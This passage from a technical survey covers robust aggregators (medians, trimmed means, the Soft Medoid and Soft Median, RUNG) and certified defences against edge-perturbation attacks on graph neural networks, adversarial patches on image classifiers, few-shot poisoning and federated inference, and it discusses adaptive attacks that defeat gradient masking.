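$$a_v=\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{h_u}{\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(v)|}},$$

where $h_u$ is the vector of node $u$ and $N(v)$ contains the neighbours of $v$ and $v$ itself. A false edge adds one more vector to this sum, so the bad inputs are a minority until the attacker has added as many edges as the node had inputs.

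Adding a single edge is often enough to change an ordinary GCN's prediction for a node. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) tried every possible change of a single edge at every node. Adding one edge could change the prediction for 79.6% of the nodes in Cora, a close relative of Cora ML, and for 84.7% in Citeseer. Deleting one edge could do so for only about 14% of nodes in either graph.

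### Medians and trimmed means

Chen and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in a GCN with a coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean and changed nothing else. Their trimmed mean drops the largest 45% and the smallest 45% of the values, rounding each count down. It equals the median for every node with up to nine neighbours, and the average node in Cora has about four. The two versions are therefore nearly the same model and give similar results.

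On clean graphs, the median and trimmed mean matched the GCN, scoring 87.0% and 87.2% on Cora against its 86.6%. A mean or a median ignores how many neighbours a node has, which limits what the network can distinguish. The attack, Nettack, uses a simplified GCN to pick harmful edges, and it changed one to five edges at each of 1,000 target nodes. The robustness score multiplies the accuracy at each number of changed edges by that number and adds up the results, so a perfect model gets 15.

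| Graph | GCN | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
| Cora-ML | 2.95 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Pubmed | 1.14 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

The median more than doubles the GCN's score on Cora, but its 4.59 out of 15 is a weighted average accuracy of only 31%, largely because of small neighbourhoods. A paper with one citation has two good inputs, its neighbour and itself, so adding two false edges makes half of its inputs false. When Nettack could only change edges elsewhere in the graph, the GCN scored 9.50 and the median 11.52.

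### The Soft Medoid

The medoid returns a single input, which wastes the rest and gives them no gradient, so Geisler and colleagues smoothed the choice. Their Soft Medoid is a weighted mean $\sum_i s_ix_i$ with weights

$$s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\frac1T\sum_j\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\big)}.$$

The result approaches the medoid as the temperature $T$ falls to zero, and the mean as $T$ grows and the weights even out.

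For the seven numbers in the first section, the distances from a 1.0 to the other six add up to 49.6, and the distances from the 50 add up to 294. With $T=1$, the 50 has practically no weight, and the output is 1.01.

Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point is one half at any finite temperature. The idea is easiest to see if $c$ good inputs all lie at the origin and $b$ bad ones lie together at distance $p$. The distances from a bad input add up to $cp$ and those from a good one to $bp$, so a bad input's weight, relative to a good one's, is

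$$e^{-(c-b)p/T}.$$

If most inputs are good, this weight shrinks exponentially while the distance $p$ grows linearly. An outlier's influence therefore approaches zero as it moves farther away.

The guarantee holds even at $T=1000$, where the Soft Medoid is a poor defence. The seven numbers then give 6.7, not far from the mean of 8.0. If the 50 becomes 5,000, the output drops back to 1.0. The dangerous outlier lies in between. In the simplified arrangement above, the damage peaks near $p=T/(c-b)$, and the output can move by at most

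$$\frac{bT}{e\,c\,(c-b)}.$$

This limit is proportional to the temperature, which does not affect the breakdown point. With six good inputs, the limit is 25 times larger when there are five bad inputs than when there is one. Geisler and colleagues proved that the error is finite in general but did not derive a formula for it.

In a graph, the inputs have edge weights, which the Soft Medoid applies to both the distances and the final average. Its output stays bounded as long as the bad neighbours have less than half the total weight.

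Geisler and colleagues measured robustness mainly with certificates, proofs that no attack up to a given size can change a prediction. The proofs apply to a vote over the network's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph. The last column below gives the average number of added edges a node provably withstands, counting a wrongly classified node as zero. "Diffusion" is a preprocessing step that the next part explains.

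| Graph | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Added edges withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | GCN | 82.3 | 0.21 |
| | Coordinate-wise median, diffusion | 80.1 | 0.32 |
| | Medoid, diffusion | 72.4 | 0.51 |
| | Soft Medoid, $T=1$, diffusion | 82.3 | 0.52 |
| | Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$, diffusion | 77.0 | 0.66 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 71.0 | 0.11 |
| | Soft Medoid, $T=1$, diffusion | 71.1 | 0.32 |
| | Soft Medoid, $T=0.2$, diffusion | 70.2 | 0.60 |

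The best setting triples the GCN's certified robustness on Cora ML and multiplies it by 5.5 on Citeseer. On Cora ML it lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points, but the setting with $T=1$ still more than doubles certified robustness without lowering clean accuracy. All the certified values are below one edge per node. Certificates understate what a network can withstand, but these give no reason to think that a typical node is safe from a few false citations.

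### Nodes with few neighbours

A robust estimator needs enough good inputs to outweigh the bad ones. Most nodes in real graphs have few neighbours, and it is hard to tell which of a few vectors is the outlier. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of edges an attacker must change to make a network misclassify a chosen node is usually proportional to the node's number of neighbours. One changed edge did as much harm to nodes with one neighbour as five did to nodes with five.

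Geisler and colleagues therefore gave every node more inputs. Graph diffusion replaces the direct edges with weights from personalised PageRank, which follows random walks that keep returning to the starting node. A paper then also receives vectors from the papers its neighbours cite, up to the 64 with the largest weights. Diffusion alone did not improve the certificates on Cora ML, where the network withstood 0.20 added edges compared with the GCN's 0.21. Combined with the Soft Medoid, it improved the robustness of nodes with few neighbours by up to eight times. However, a random walk can also cross a false edge and bring in more bad vectors.

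### The Soft Median

The Soft Medoid compares every pair of neighbours, which takes too much memory on large graphs. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, measured distances from a single centre instead. Their Soft Median first computes the coordinate-wise median $\bar x$ and then averages the inputs with weights proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert}{T\sqrt d}\Big),$$

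where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The factor $\sqrt d$ allows for the growth of typical distances with dimension. The breakdown point is again one half, and the cost grows with the number of neighbours instead of its square.

"Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale" tests the Soft Median on Cora ML by changing 10% of the edges with PR-BCD, the paper's own gradient attack, aimed at an ordinary GCN. The GCN's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 64.5%. Diffusion raised accuracy under attack to 67.4%, and adding the Soft Median raised it to 75.2%, so the robust estimator contributed most of the gain. The Soft Medoid scored 76.1%. On a citation graph with 111 million nodes, an attacker who could change a quarter of a target's edges succeeded about 90% of the time against an ordinary model and 30% against one with the Soft Median.

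One of their measurements shows that the breakdown point is a poor guide to robustness against attacks with a realistic budget. They compared the vectors after one round of aggregation on a clean graph and on an attacked one, and the error with the Soft Median was only about 20% lower than with the GCN's sum. The estimator's advantage over the mean is smaller for moderate outliers, which are the only kind real nodes can send. The paper warns that an optimal breakdown point does not prove robustness against attack.

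### Attacks built for each defence

Almost every test of a graph defence before 2022 used edges chosen to fool an ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences, picked seven that covered the main types, and designed an attack for each. They attacked the whole test set at once (global attacks) and single nodes (local attacks), altering the graph either before or after training. They tuned the defences and the ordinary GCN with equal care.

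"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" tested defences with attacks tailored to each one. These attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average, compared with attacks prepared on a GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. SVD-GCN, which smooths the graph by approximating it with a simpler matrix, fell below 24% accuracy on Cora ML after changes to 2% of the edges. The first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to develop. Only the Soft Median and GRAND, a method that trains on randomly blanked features, kept some protection, and only in some settings.

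Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023) later directly attacked six of the seven defences in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*. The table shows the reported accuracy on Cora ML, in percent. In the last column, the attacker could change half as many edges as each target node had.

| Defence | How it works | Clean | 10% of all edges changed | Half the target's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
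| None (GCN) | | 85.0 | 69.6 | 12.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between papers with too few shared words | 83.7 | 68.3 | 17.3 |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain vectors | 85.7 | 69.1 | 18.0 |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly blanked features | 86.1 | 70.7 | 18.7 |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph while training | 85.6 | 71.0 | 21.3 |
| GNNGuard | Gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes | 83.1 | 70.2 | 30.7 |
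| Soft Median | Robust aggregation | 85.0 | 75.5 | 62.7 |

Robust aggregation is the best of these ideas, but accuracy under attack is still far below clean accuracy, and the gap widens as the attacker can change more edges. When the attacker could change 1.5 times as many edges as the target node had, the Soft Median's accuracy was 8.0%.

An ordinary gradient attack on the Soft Median gets no information about edges that don't exist yet, because the layer computes distances only for existing neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues got around this robust aggregator by computing the distance to every node during the attack, removing the step that keeps only the 64 largest weights, and starting from changes that had already worked on a GCN.

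When the target was a single node, the false neighbours that succeeded had features closer to the target's than in attacks on a GCN, presumably because the robust layer would treat dissimilar ones as outliers. The attack also deleted real edges more often than it did against a GCN, and no estimator can give weight to a missing neighbour. Similarity mattered less under global attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that changing many edges shifts what counts as an outlier.

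### The bias of the absolute penalty

Hou, Feng and colleagues found that three defences, the Soft Median, TWIRLS and ElasticGNN, did about equally well and better than the rest. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN compute node vectors that stay close to their starting values and differ little across edges. All three defences rely on penalties that grow in proportion to distance, as the median does.

Such a penalty limits the pull of each bad neighbour but never removes it. The pulls add up to a shift that Hou, Feng and colleagues call a bias. The median of the seven numbers rose in the same way as more of them went bad. In a simulation with good points around the origin and outliers around (8, 8), the absolute-penalty estimate drifted further as the share of outliers grew.

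Their remedy is the minimax concave penalty $\rho_\gamma$, which is flat beyond the threshold $\gamma$. The network, called RUNG, looks for node vectors $f_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\rho_\gamma\Big(\Big\lVert\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}}-\frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\Big\rVert\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i-f_i^{(0)}\rVert^2,$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, and $f_i^{(0)}$ is the vector that a small network computes from the node's own words. Each layer performs one round of IRLS. If $y_{ij}$ is the distance across an edge, the layer computes

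$$f_i\leftarrow\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,f_j/\sqrt{d_id_j}+\lambda f_i^{(0)}}{\sum_j w_{ij}/d_i+\lambda},\qquad w_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac1{y_{ij}}-\frac1\gamma\Big).$$

If every edge of a node is longer than $\gamma$, the edge weights are all zero and the formula returns $f_i^{(0)}$, so the network uses only the node's own word features.

The estimate is therefore "unbiased" only with respect to distant neighbours. A false neighbour within the threshold still shifts it, and the attacks on RUNG concentrated on edges between similar nodes.

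### Better than ignoring the graph?

Mujkanovic and colleagues set a useful minimum for any defence. An attacked graph network should do at least as well as an MLP, a plain network that classifies each paper from its words alone and so is unaffected by false edges. Otherwise, the user would be better off without the graph.

The table compares accuracy on Cora ML under global attacks that target each model directly. GAT, a graph attention network, averages neighbours with learned attention weights. In the ProTransformer paper, Hou and colleagues replaced that average with their robust one. Both papers list the same figures for the models they share, so the rows are comparable.

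| Network | Clean | 10% of edges changed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| GAT | 83.5 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 56.7 |
| Soft Median | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 | 62.8 | 58.1 |
| RUNG | 84.6 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 67.8 | 65.1 |
| GAT with robust attention | 84.6 | 75.5 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 66.5 |
| MLP, no graph | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

At 40%, robust attention leads plain graph attention by 9.8 points and the Soft Median by 8.4. It leads the MLP by only 1.5 points, and the reported spread across data splits is 1.2. At that level the graph contributes almost nothing, and the defence mainly keeps the graph from doing harm. The robust layers are more valuable at 10 to 30%, where they still get useful information out of a damaged graph. At 10% the Soft Median does as well as the newer designs.

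The methods differ more under local attacks. When the attacker could change up to twice as many edges as the target node had, the GCN scored 0%, the Soft Median 8.7% and RUNG 69.3%. A version of RUNG with the absolute penalty scored 14.0%, so the flat part of the new penalty accounts for 55 points. The MLP scored 72.6% on the same nodes, which fits the formula's behaviour when it discards a node's neighbours.

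These attacks may not have been the strongest possible. They used PGD, which follows gradients, but an edge beyond RUNG's threshold has zero weight and so gives no gradient. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend switching off such cutoffs while searching for an attack. Their strongest attacks on single nodes usually came from trying every possible edge near the target, though they skipped this search for the Soft Median because diffusion made it too slow. However, Hou, Feng and colleagues also attacked RUNG with edges chosen against every other model, and these did less damage than the direct attack. If RUNG seemed robust only because its gradients vanished, some of these transferred attacks should have done more.

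### Benchmarks from 2026

Some evaluations still omit attacks designed to defeat a particular defence. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments on six graphs, with the same tuning and data splits for every method. They left out such attacks, arguing that real attackers and defenders rarely know each other's methods.

GNNGuard's advantage over the GCN varied between evaluations. Six standard attacks that changed one edge per target in Cora fooled the GCN on 26 to 32% of the targets and GNNGuard on only 7 to 8%. In the direct attacks of Hou, Feng and colleagues on Cora ML, GNNGuard had almost no advantage at a small budget. With changes to a fifth of the target's edges, it scored 44.0% and the GCN 40.7%.

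The success rate of an attack also depends on which nodes are targeted. Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many neighbours are harder to attack and that earlier studies included too few of them, so they included the ten nodes with the most neighbours. This helps explain why a single edge fooled the GCN far less often in their tests than the 79.6% that Chen and colleagues found on Cora. Chen and colleagues also tried every possible edge on the model itself.

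*Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) used a median network as a baseline in tests under SGA, an attack that uses a simplified model to select edges. The median network was more stable than ordinary ones but performed well below the paper's own method, which looks for relevant nodes across the graph instead of relying on the listed neighbours, so false edges affect it less.

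*Graph Representation Learning via Adaptive Expectile Aggregation* (2026) proposes expectiles as a robust alternative to the mean. An expectile minimises squared distances but weights values above the estimate differently from those below, and the network learns the balance. Because the distances are squared, an outlier can still move the estimate without limit. If values above the estimate get a weight of 0.1 and values below it 0.9, the expectile of the seven numbers with the 50 is 1.89, much better than the mean. With −50 in place of 50, the expectile is −29.6, while the mean is −6.3. The paper tests graphs with 20 to 60% added edges, but its estimator has a breakdown point of zero.

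All the robust aggregators above also assume that connected nodes resemble each other. In graphs where they mostly don't, a layer that discards dissimilar neighbours discards useful information along with the false edges. Hou, Feng and colleagues tested RUNG mainly on graphs with high homophily and left graphs with lower homophily to future work.

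## When can the protection be proved?

A robust layer limits the error in its own output, but a user needs the network's final decision to be right. Even a small error can change a nearly tied decision. The error also passes into the next layer, whose guarantee assumes that most of its inputs are clean.

### How corruption spreads

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel of an image, and every neuron in a 3-by-3 convolution combines its nine inputs with a robust estimator. The pixel is an input to nine neurons. Each neuron limits the damage, but most of their outputs still change slightly, just as the trimmed mean of the seven numbers moved from 1.0 to 1.04. In the second layer, the neuron at the centre of the affected block can then have all nine of its inputs altered, so its guarantee no longer applies.

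After $L$ such layers, one pixel can affect $(2L+1)^2$ positions. In a 32-by-32 image, 11 layers let a pixel at the centre affect 529 of the 1,024 positions, so a robust pooling layer at the end doesn't have a majority of clean inputs either. Attention spreads corruption even faster, because one corrupted token can alter every token's output in a single layer.

Beyond that point, a proof has to track the size of the error instead of the number of bad inputs, and the bounds soon become too loose to be useful. If each layer can double an error, ten layers can multiply it by 1,024. For standard attention with unbounded inputs, there is no fixed limit on how much a single layer can multiply an error.

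In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) measured how the effect of an adversarial patch spreads through ResNet-50. Each of the network's final features depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the 224-by-224 image. They classified each feature separately, with and without a patch covering 3% of the pixels. On ImageNet, the patch raised the share of features assigned to a wrong class from 59.9% to 84.4%. On ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset, the share rose from 15.3% to 56.4%. The network misclassified over 99% of the attacked images in both datasets. The patch also produced extremely large scores for the wrong class, and average pooling does not limit their effect on the result.

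### Features that see only a small region

The remedy is to keep the corruption from spreading before the vote. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3-by-3 convolutions with 1-by-1 convolutions, which don't mix neighbouring positions. In its three versions, each feature depends on a region 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a score for every class from each feature, then adds up the scores for each class.

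A patch can affect only the features whose regions overlap it. Along one side of the image, let the regions be $r$ pixels wide and start every $s$ pixels, so that feature $i$ sees pixels $is$ to $is+r-1$. A patch of width $p$ covers pixels $a$ to $a+p-1$. The two overlap exactly when

$$a-r+1\le is\le a+p-1 .$$

This range contains $p+r-1$ whole numbers. At most

$$w=\Big\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\Big\rceil$$

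of them are multiples of $s$, so the patch touches at most $w$ features along each side, or $w^2$ in total.

For example, a 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image. BagNet's regions start every 8 pixels. With 17-pixel regions, $w$ is 48/8 = 6, so the patch touches at most 36 of the 676 features, or about 5%. With 33-pixel regions, it touches at most 64.

### Certifying a vote

A single bad feature with an unlimited score can change the total by any amount, even when the number of bad features is bounded. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) therefore clips the scores before adding them up.

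Suppose 100 features each give every class a score between 0 and 1, and a patch can affect at most 9 of them. On the clean image, the true class totals 60 and its closest rival 35. At worst, the patch lowers the true class by 9 and raises the rival by 9, leaving 51 against 44, so no such patch can change the decision, whatever its content or position. If the totals were 60 and 45, the worst case would be 51 against 54, and the protection could not be proved this way, though an actual attack might still fail.

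In general, the lead must exceed twice the number of touched features, here 18. Using the touched features' actual scores makes the proof tighter. As *DetectorGuard* (2021) explains, a class's lowest possible total comes from setting its touched features to zero. Suppose the totals are 52 and 36, a lead of 16, and the worst 9 features gave the true class 7 and its rival 3. The patch can at most remove the true class's 7 and raise the rival's 3 to 9, leaving 45 against 42, so the decision is safe. The check must cover every possible patch position.

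Xiang and colleagues used the fact that the touched features all lie in one block. Their rule, robust masking, does the following for each class:

1. Set negative scores to zero.
2. Find the $w$-by-$w$ block of features with the highest total for that class.
3. Remove that block and add up the remaining scores.

The prediction is the class with the highest remaining total. An attacker who adds evidence for a wrong class can't raise its remaining total above the clean evidence outside the touched block. If the touched block has a total of $e$ for that class, the rule removes a block with a total of at least $e$, because the touched block was a candidate. For the true class, the worst case is that the patch wipes out the evidence in one block and the rule then removes another block.

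Suppose each of the 100 features gives 0.6 to the true class and 0.35 to its rival. With clipping alone, the worst-case totals are 54.6 for the true class and 40.85 for the rival, a lead of 13.75. With masking, they are 49.2 and 31.85, a lead of 17.35. Masking also needs no upper limit on the scores. This helps BagNet, because capping the scores of its 17-pixel version at 5 lowered its clean accuracy on ImageNette from 95.9% to 87.9%.

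Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the check proves that no patch of the stated size can change the answer. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy against any such patch, including one designed to defeat the defence. The table gives percentages from Xiang and colleagues for patches covering 2% of the pixels, or 2.4% on CIFAR-10. The strip method classifies narrow vertical strips of the image separately and takes a majority vote.

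| Method | ImageNet, clean | Certified | ImageNette, clean | Certified | CIFAR-10, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.1 | none | 99.6 | none | 97.0 | none |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5 | 7.1 | 94.9 | 60.9 | 84.2 | 9.3 |
| Strips, majority vote | 44.4 | 14.0 | 92.1 | 79.1 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| Strips, robust masking | 43.6 | 15.7 | 92.1 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 57.7 |
| BagNet, robust masking | 54.6 | 26.0 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 83.9 | 47.3 |

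Most of the lost clean accuracy on ImageNet comes from the small regions. An undefended BagNet scores 56.5%, about 20 points below ResNet-50, and robust masking lowers accuracy by only another 2 points. Masking accounts for only part of the lead over Clipped BagNet. Xiang and colleagues trained their network with the most useful block of features removed, which made it spread its evidence. Without that training, robust masking certified 13.3% of ImageNet images instead of 26.0%.

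These guarantees depend on the attack model. Robust masking removes one block per class, which limits its robustness against several patches, as *DetectorGuard* notes. A clipped vote can handle several patches by counting all the features they touch, but the winning class then needs a larger lead. An attack that makes small changes across the whole image touches every feature, so the certificates guarantee nothing against it.

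### Hiding parts of the image

The strongest recent certificates avoid small regions by masking the image itself. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) works with any classifier. It uses a grid of square masks, large enough and close enough together that at least one hides the patch wherever it is, and classifies a copy of the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If not, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority and adds every second mask in turn. If a copy keeps its label under all of them, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

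An image is certified if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks. The copy whose first mask hides the patch then keeps the right label under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label still shows some of the patch, so its label changes when the second mask hides the patch. Therefore, only the right label can stay the same under every second mask.

In the *CertMask* comparison (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), PatchCleanser with a vision transformer reached 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches, far above the 26.0% of robust masking. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer.

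Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for their method, which needs only one round of masks. It places the masks so that exactly six hide any patch, then looks for a label that appears exactly six times among the predictions on the masked copies. Their theorems prove that the masks cover the patch but not that the vote returns the right label. If the patch changed the predictions on all but one of the copies in which it was visible, the true label would appear seven times. The method would then fall back on the majority label, which could be wrong. The 75.5% is therefore less certain than the PatchCleanser figure.

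Masking fails when the evidence for a class lies in one small part of the image. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, where a small central symbol determines the class. With normally trained networks, it certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the images. It certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

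Training on images covered by random pairs of the same masks raised certified accuracy to 53.5% for a small network and 60.0% for ResNet-50. The defended ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images and trained each network once, but the gain is far too large to be due to chance.

The certificates above apply to a clean image and cover all its patched versions, but a deployed system may receive an image that is already patched. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that earlier masking defences can never certify a patched input that the underlying classifier mislabels, even if they certified the clean original. These defences require the classifier to give every masked copy the same label as the unmasked input, but it gives the true label to the copy that hides the patch and a wrong label to the unmasked input.

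Zhou and colleagues apply up to four masks and use different checks for clean and patched inputs. Their method certified 35.1% of ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches, while the best earlier masking defence certified none. The certification assumes that every input is either clean or has a single patch within the size limit.

A weaker guarantee, that the true class stays among the model's top few predictions, can be proved for much larger patches. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certified this for 29.9% to 57.3% of the samples with 96-pixel patches.

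### Poisoned examples in few-shot classification

Some systems already have several separate estimates of the same thing, so they need no special network to isolate bad inputs. In few-shot classification, a user provides a few labelled examples per class. A pretrained encoder turns each example into a vector, and the system assigns a new image to the class whose example vectors are nearest to its own. The encoder processes each example separately, so a poisoned example can't alter the vectors of the others.

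Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, sort the distances from the new image to a class's examples, drop the $M$ largest and $M$ smallest, and sum the rest. If an attacker replaces $T \le M$ examples, the kept distances can shift by at most $T$ places in the sorted list.

Suppose the distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and $M=2$. The kept distances are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1. One poisoned example can raise the sum to at most 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 or lower it to no less than 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0. The prediction is safe if the highest possible sum for the chosen class stays below the lowest possible sum for every other class, however the attacker divides the poisoned examples between the two classes being compared.

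Their encoder, CLIP, maps text and images into the same space, so they also add the distance between the new image and a caption such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The attacker controls the examples but not the captions, so each class has a clean reference point. The weight of this term depends on the distances between the class's examples and the caption, so Lai and colleagues trim those distances too.

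On tiered-ImageNet with three poisoned examples, the method reached 92% certified accuracy, compared with 70% for an earlier method that trims distances without using captions. On CIFAR-FS, with five classes and ten examples each, it scored 98% on clean data and the earlier method scored 88%. The default test used ten rounds with one new image per class, which is 50 images for five classes, so each image changes the score by two percentage points.

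An attacker usually has to use the same poisoned examples against all new images. Lai and colleagues also certified 100 images together under this condition, which gave 94% on CIFAR-FS with four poisoned examples. The earlier method, which assumes a separate attack on each image, gave 37%.

### Combining the outputs of several parties

*Robust Federated Inference* considers a server that combines class probabilities from $n$ models owned by different parties, of which up to $f$ may send anything. The trimmed mean gives the same decision as the clean average if the lead of the top class in the clean average is at least

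$$\frac{2\sigma\,\big(\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt f\,\big)}{\sqrt{n-f}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the trimmed mean's constant from the section on vectors and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of any class's probability across the models. With 17 models and one bad one, the lead must be about $1.85\sigma$. With four bad ones it must be about $5.6\sigma$. A lead can't exceed 1, so the proof then never applies if $\sigma$ is above 0.18, which is a modest level of disagreement.

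The standard estimators did not do well in experiments where four of the 17 models were bad. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, across six attacks.

| How the server combines outputs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6 | 39.3 | 54.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 27.8 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Geometric median | 25.4 | 39.0 | 52.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2 | 44.9 | 55.3 |
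| Trained aggregator with trimmed mean | 48.2 | 49.6 | 77.5 |

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so even with the plain mean, four bad models can't move any class's average by more than 4/17, or about 0.24. This limit leaves little for robust estimators to improve. The trained aggregator, which went through adversarial training, passes each model's probabilities through a small network, combines the results with a trimmed mean, and uses a second network to make the prediction. The trimmed mean helps more here because the small network's outputs need not be probabilities. In a separate ablation with five attacks, adding the trimmed mean to an aggregator without adversarial training raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 47.4% to 67.0%.

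The guarantee for the trained aggregator weakens as its two networks become more sensitive, because the second can amplify any error that remains after the trimmed mean. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several networks by a geometric median, but its certificate relies on randomized smoothing.

### Overlapping robot predictions

Many robot controllers predict a short sequence of movements from each camera observation and make a new prediction before that sequence has finished, so several predictions cover each moment. The usual method combines them with a weighted mean. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (Jiang, 2026) replaces the mean with a coordinate-wise median, which takes one line of code and no retraining.

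If $q$ of the $M$ predictions are bad and $2q<M$, the median stays within the range of the good predictions in every coordinate. In each coordinate, the median lies between the $(q+1)$-th smallest and the $(q+1)$-th largest value. Only $q$ values are bad, so at least one good value is no larger than the $(q+1)$-th smallest, and at least one is no smaller than the $(q+1)$-th largest.

Jiang checked this in simulation by attacking the camera images at selected moments. In 53,704 time steps where some, but fewer than half, of the predictions were corrupted, the median always stayed within the range of the clean predictions, while the mean fell outside it in 81% to 93% of the steps, depending on the setting. When exactly half the predictions were corrupted, the median fell outside the range in 71% to 84% of the steps.

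The median's largest gain over the mean came in a task where a robot arm puts a can into a bin. With three corrupted observations in every seven, the success rate over 200 episodes rose from 0.335 to 0.675. At some moments, four of the eight predictions covering that moment were corrupted, so the guarantee didn't hold throughout. Across 25 combinations of task, settings and corruption level, the median was never worse than the mean and was significantly better in 15. On clean data, the success rate changed by between −0.04 and +0.07, never significantly.

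The proof covers only the command sent to the arm, so the task can still fail. Jiang simulated an attacker who chose every corrupted value to push the median as far as possible within the clean range. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, the success rate under this attack was 0.835 when three of seven observations were corrupted. The rate fell to 0.650 when the attacker pushed in the same direction at consecutive moments.

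The method gives no protection against a patch fixed in the scene. Such a patch looks much the same in every camera image, so it shifts all the overlapping predictions by nearly the same amount, and the median shifts with them. Under this attack, 19% of episodes succeeded with either the mean or the median.

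## Do the gains survive attackers who know the aggregator?

A certificate holds against every attack within its budget, but most robust aggregators don't have one. The evidence for them is that particular attacks failed, which can happen because no harmful input exists or because the attack didn't find one.

Robust aggregators make harmful inputs hard to find because most strong attacks follow the gradient, and these layers give no gradient to the inputs they drop. Suppose a layer takes the median of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the attacker controls the four values that are not 1.0. A small change to any of the four leaves the median at 1.0, so all four gradients are zero and a gradient-based attack never changes the values. But setting all four to 50 raises the median to 50.

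Gradient attacks can fail in a similar way against the truncated quadratic. With a threshold of 0.5 and six good numbers that average 1.0, a bad input at 1.8 has no influence and no gradient. Moving it to 1.4 would bring it inside the threshold and raise the estimate to 1.06, but the zero gradient gives the attacker no direction to follow. With Welsch's penalty, the input at 1.8 has a small negative gradient, so an attacker who wants a higher output correctly moves it inwards. A smoother penalty can therefore be easier to attack, and its measured robustness can be more believable.

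### A layer built to hide its gradient

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) used this effect on purpose in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. Their activation function keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is a poor predictor of the output a short distance away.

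The reported robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, was 13.1% without adversarial training and 50.0% with it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first ran the usual gradient attack for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find harmful images only by chance. They then plotted the loss near clean images and saw flat stretches separated by jumps, even when the image changed by no more than 0.1%.

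Their final attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, robust accuracy was 0% for the first network and 0.16% for the second.

The second figure is worse than adversarial training alone would give. In the comparison by Hou and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ordinary layers kept 42.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. If the attack used in training can't find harmful inputs, the network never learns to resist them. The same could happen to any trimming layer trained adversarially with a weak attack.

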